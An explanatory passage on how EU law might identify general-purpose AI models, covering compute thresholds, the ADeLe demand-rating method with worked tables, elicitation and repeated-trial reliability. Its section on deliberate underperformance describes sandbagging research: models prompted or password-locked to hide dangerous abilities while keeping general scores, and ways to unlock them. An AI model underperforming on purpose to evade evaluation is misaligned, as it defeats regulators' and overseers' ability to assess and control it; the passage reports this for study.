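The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training starts. It can contest the presumption with benchmark results, including results forecast from smaller models, but not by promising safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute implies that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier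 in 2026 were trained with less compute than that.

### The argument over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the approach as a first filter. They argue that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can quantify it, and that outsiders can verify it. Most importantly, compute can be known before training because developers plan large runs in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before any behavioural test is possible. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold doesn't affect small developers.

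Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use a compute threshold to decide which models require notification and closer study, and then use evaluations to decide which safeguards those models need.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, was more critical of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, further training and new ways of using a model all add ability with little extra training compute. She also thought that policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, no deployed model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order, so the threshold covered only hypothetical future models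 and did not address the harms of existing ones. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

Much of the later evidence supports her first objection. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable. The Commission could lower the threshold, but its only revision raised it.

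But Hooker's objections count less against a filter than against a final verdict. A filter is useful if it catches nearly all the models that matter and places little burden on the developers of the others it catches. At 10²³ operations, a company caught by mistake has to write some documents or argue that its model is an exception. Missing a broad model below the line is a more serious error, and it is harder to notice because a compute rule doesn't require anyone to test such a model. A lower line reduces that risk, so on this view the original 10²² operations was the safer choice, despite the extra paperwork for small developers.

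A filter also needs a second stage. For models near the 10²⁵ threshold, the Act provides one by letting developers submit test results and the Commission run its own evaluations. At 10²³, the second stage is the vague question of whether a model competently performs a wide range of tasks.

### Rating what each question demands

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes to answer that question by testing generality directly. The study gives the researchers' views, not the Commission's, and leaves the final threshold to the authorities.

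They object to averaging a model's accuracy over many benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a random guess succeeds. Their alternative is Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. It rates how much of each ability every question demands, so that results from different benchmarks can be put on the same scale.

Before testing, an evaluator excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. This would rule out the Tiny Recursive Model, which can only output a grid. The evaluator tests other models in the medium they were built for, such as text or speech. If a model handles several media, its best result counts.

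Burden and colleagues started from a list of 14 abilities, based partly on theories of human intelligence, and chose the four they considered most relevant. The table describes these four and gives ratings for an invented question, which asks which train in a 40-page timetable is the last to reach Ghent before noon, and how long it takes.

| Domain | What it covers | Demand of the timetable question |
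|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | Finding the relevant items in a mass of information | 3 |
| Comprehension and expression | Understanding and producing meaningful language or other content | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples or instructions | 0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Working with numbers, rules and inferences | 1 |

A rating of zero means that the question doesn't need the ability. Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed rubrics for the ratings and had a language model apply them to more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Human reviewers then checked the process, which would have been hard to do by hand.

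The evaluator then finds the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. For each domain, the evaluator groups questions by their demand in that domain and calculates the model's success rate in each group, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability. The timetable question, for example, is a poor test of arithmetic, because a model that fails it has probably failed at the searching. Suppose a model gets these results on the remaining questions about quantitative and logical reasoning.

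| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions solved | 90% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

A straight line between levels 2 and 3 puts the 50 per cent point at 2.4, which is the model's ability in this domain. The Epoch Capabilities Index also places a model where it should score 50 per cent, but this method rates difficulty by the content of the questions, not by how other models did on them.

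### From a profile to a verdict

Repeating this for each domain gives a profile. Suppose the same model scores 4.5 in attention and search, 4.5 in comprehension and expression, 4.0 in learning and abstraction, and 2.4 in reasoning. To get a yes or no, a regulator has to combine the four scores. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average and a count of the domains that reach a threshold. The table shows the result of each rule for this model, with an invented threshold of 3.75.

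| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.85 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.73 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 3.60 | No |
| At least three of the four domains reach 3.75 | 3 | Yes |
| All four domains reach 3.75 | 3 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets strong domains make up for a weak one. The geometric mean allows less of this, and the harmonic mean the least. A regulator who wants to cover every model with broad ability would choose the arithmetic mean or the three-domain rule, and one who wants to exempt models with uneven ability would choose one of the others.

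### Results for existing models

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models, and the table includes 11 of them. The R1 students are DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. The scores are arithmetic means. The last column gives the highest threshold each model reaches out of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.5, which span the range the researchers explored.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Generality score | Highest threshold reached |
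|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 1.61 | None |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 | 3.63 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 3.73 | 3.0 |
| R1 student | 1.5 | 2.85 | None |
| R1 student | 7 | 3.68 | 3.0 |
| R1 student | 14 | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| R1 student | 32 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 2.30 | None |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.90 | 3.0 |
| o1-mini | undisclosed | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| o1 | undisclosed | 5.33 | 4.5 |

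Within a family, larger models scored higher, although the gains shrank among the largest. Across families, size and compute were both poor guides. The student, with 14 billion parameters, beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, although Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the larger model, roughly 25 times as many as went into the student's base model. European law would presume that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk, but this test, with a threshold of 4.0, would not class it as general-purpose.

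The lower line works better at the bottom of the table. The billion-parameter Llama scored only 1.61, which fails all three thresholds Burden and colleagues consider, but recital 98 would include it. DeepSeek's smallest student also fails all three and is above the 10²³ line, but a filter can still be useful if it includes a few models like these.

The choice between the arithmetic and harmonic mean hardly mattered for these models. Their abilities were fairly even, so the two averages usually differed by less than 0.1. The threshold mattered far more. Burden and colleagues think that 3.0 to 3.5 would admit too many models and 4.5 only the very best, while an intermediate value such as 4.0 matches what experts would call general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that 4.0 would include, but its published average is only 3.90. They also suggest requiring models to pass in three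 of the four domains, since even the best have blind spots, and reviewing the chosen rule as models improve.

These results also depend heavily on the choice of domains. None of the four directly measures factual recall, where small models are weakest. If recall were a fifth domain, the 14-billion-parameter student's lead over the much larger Llama 3.1 would shrink and might disappear. Burden and colleagues also left out planning, social understanding and vision, and acknowledge that other selections would be defensible.

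Another weakness is that Burden and colleagues have not yet calibrated the scale, and the scores above come from the uncalibrated rubrics. They propose to calibrate it against people, so that about one person in 10ˡ could solve a question at level l. If the calibration held, a threshold of 4.0 would require a model to solve half the questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer, which few people would call the minimum for competence.

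### Predicting success on new tasks

A profile would be more convincing evidence of generality if it also predicted results on tasks outside the test. To check this, researchers rate questions from those tasks with the same rubrics. They then train a separate program on the model's earlier answers, and it uses the ratings to estimate the model's chance of getting each new question right.

Burden and colleagues report that such predictions routinely reach an AUROC of 0.85 or higher. For a question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program rated success more likely on the first. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. At 0.85, the program puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

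A static property such as training compute gives every question the same forecast, or at best one forecast per benchmark, while a demand profile can identify which questions a model will probably fail. But a program could rank the questions well and still predict 40 successes out of 100 when the model gets 60. Anyone counting the tasks on which a model reaches a set score would therefore need to check that the predicted chances match the real success rates. The rubrics also cover only the demands they describe, so a task that is hard for some other reason would look easy.

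### Cost and timing

The test takes very little compute. If each of the 16,000 questions took 2,000 tokens, a model with a billion parameters would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations to answer them all, less than a millionth of the 10²³ that training it might have taken. The questions need to be rated only once, and one pass through them measures all the abilities.

The demanding part is comparing models with people. Confirming that one person in 100,000 can solve a question would take about 100,000 participants to expect even one success. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on moderately difficult questions and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. Both methods add uncertainty around the level where the legal threshold would be set, because even a threshold of 3.0 corresponds to one person in 1,000. The scale also depends on who takes the test, so graduates and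 the general public would produce different scales.

Developers also cannot test a model's behaviour before the model exists, but the Act requires them to notify the Commission while they are still planning a training run at the 10²⁵ scale. Forecasts from smaller models of the same family can only partly replace such a test.

### Leaked questions

The ADeLe questions come from published benchmarks, so a developer's training data may well contain many of them, by accident or on purpose. A model that has memorised answers would look broader than it is. Burden and colleagues recommend monitoring for leaks, replacing questions regularly, and rewording them to see whether the score stays the same.

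ADeLe makes test questions easier to replace than they are in an ordinary benchmark. Replacing an ordinary benchmark's questions changes its difficulty, so old and new scores are no longer comparable. With ADeLe, an evaluator can rate new questions by the same rubrics and put the results on the same scale. Microsoft has already tested a model on new questions on a small scale, when it used a new mathematics contest to test Phi-4. A regulator would still need someone to keep writing private questions.

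### Weak elicitation

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester didn't know how to bring it out. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and software that organises a model's work. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. More recently, better software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 30 points.

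Burden and colleagues would fix the prompts, settings and tools in advance and use the same ones for every model. This makes comparisons fairer, but the standard settings will suit some models better than others. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers submit their own setup alongside the standard one. Success under either setup would show that a model has the ability, but failure under both would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, so a score is best read as a lower limit on what the model can do.

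### Deliberate underperformance

Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a legal test would give developers a reason to want low scores, because a developer whose model scored just under the threshold would escape the obligations. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompts could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge without lowering their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

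Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in the same year that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore abilities hidden behind a password. This sometimes also unlocked other abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. The technique was less reliable without good demonstrations, which might be unavailable if a model were more skilled at the hidden task than the people testing it.

Burden and colleagues recommend restricted access to the test questions and controlled conditions. Developers also face a commercial check, since a company that advertises a model as a capable assistant would find it hard to explain why it fails a regulator's test. The Commission also has the power to run its own evaluations. These checks would not help much against a model that underperformed without its developer's knowledge.

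### One success and reliable success

The last difficulty is the meaning of "competently". ADeLe rates a model's ability at the level where the model succeeds half the time, but few employers would call a person with that success rate competent.

A regulator could apply a stricter standard, such as 80 or 95 per cent, to the same data without running new tests, although the thresholds for generality would have to change to match. In the invented results for reasoning, the model solved 90 per cent of questions at level 1 and 60 per cent at level 2, so raising the standard to 80 per cent would lower its ability in that domain from 2.4 to about 1.3.

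But two very different models can have the same success rate across many questions. Suppose two models each solve 50 of 100 questions. The first always solves the same 50, and the second has an even chance on every question. If each model had to get a question right five times in a row, the first would still pass 50 and the second would pass about three. A test can only tell them apart by asking the same questions repeatedly.

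*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, is a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the five averaged 86 per cent. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst.

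With a pass mark of 95 per cent, all five models pass the exam on the first measure, but their average on the second is well below that mark. Occasional errors can produce a gap this large. If a model got each try right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get five tries in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Vision is on Burden and colleagues' list of 14 abilities but not among the four they chose, so a model could count as general on their profile without being tested on the ability behind most of the errors on this exam.
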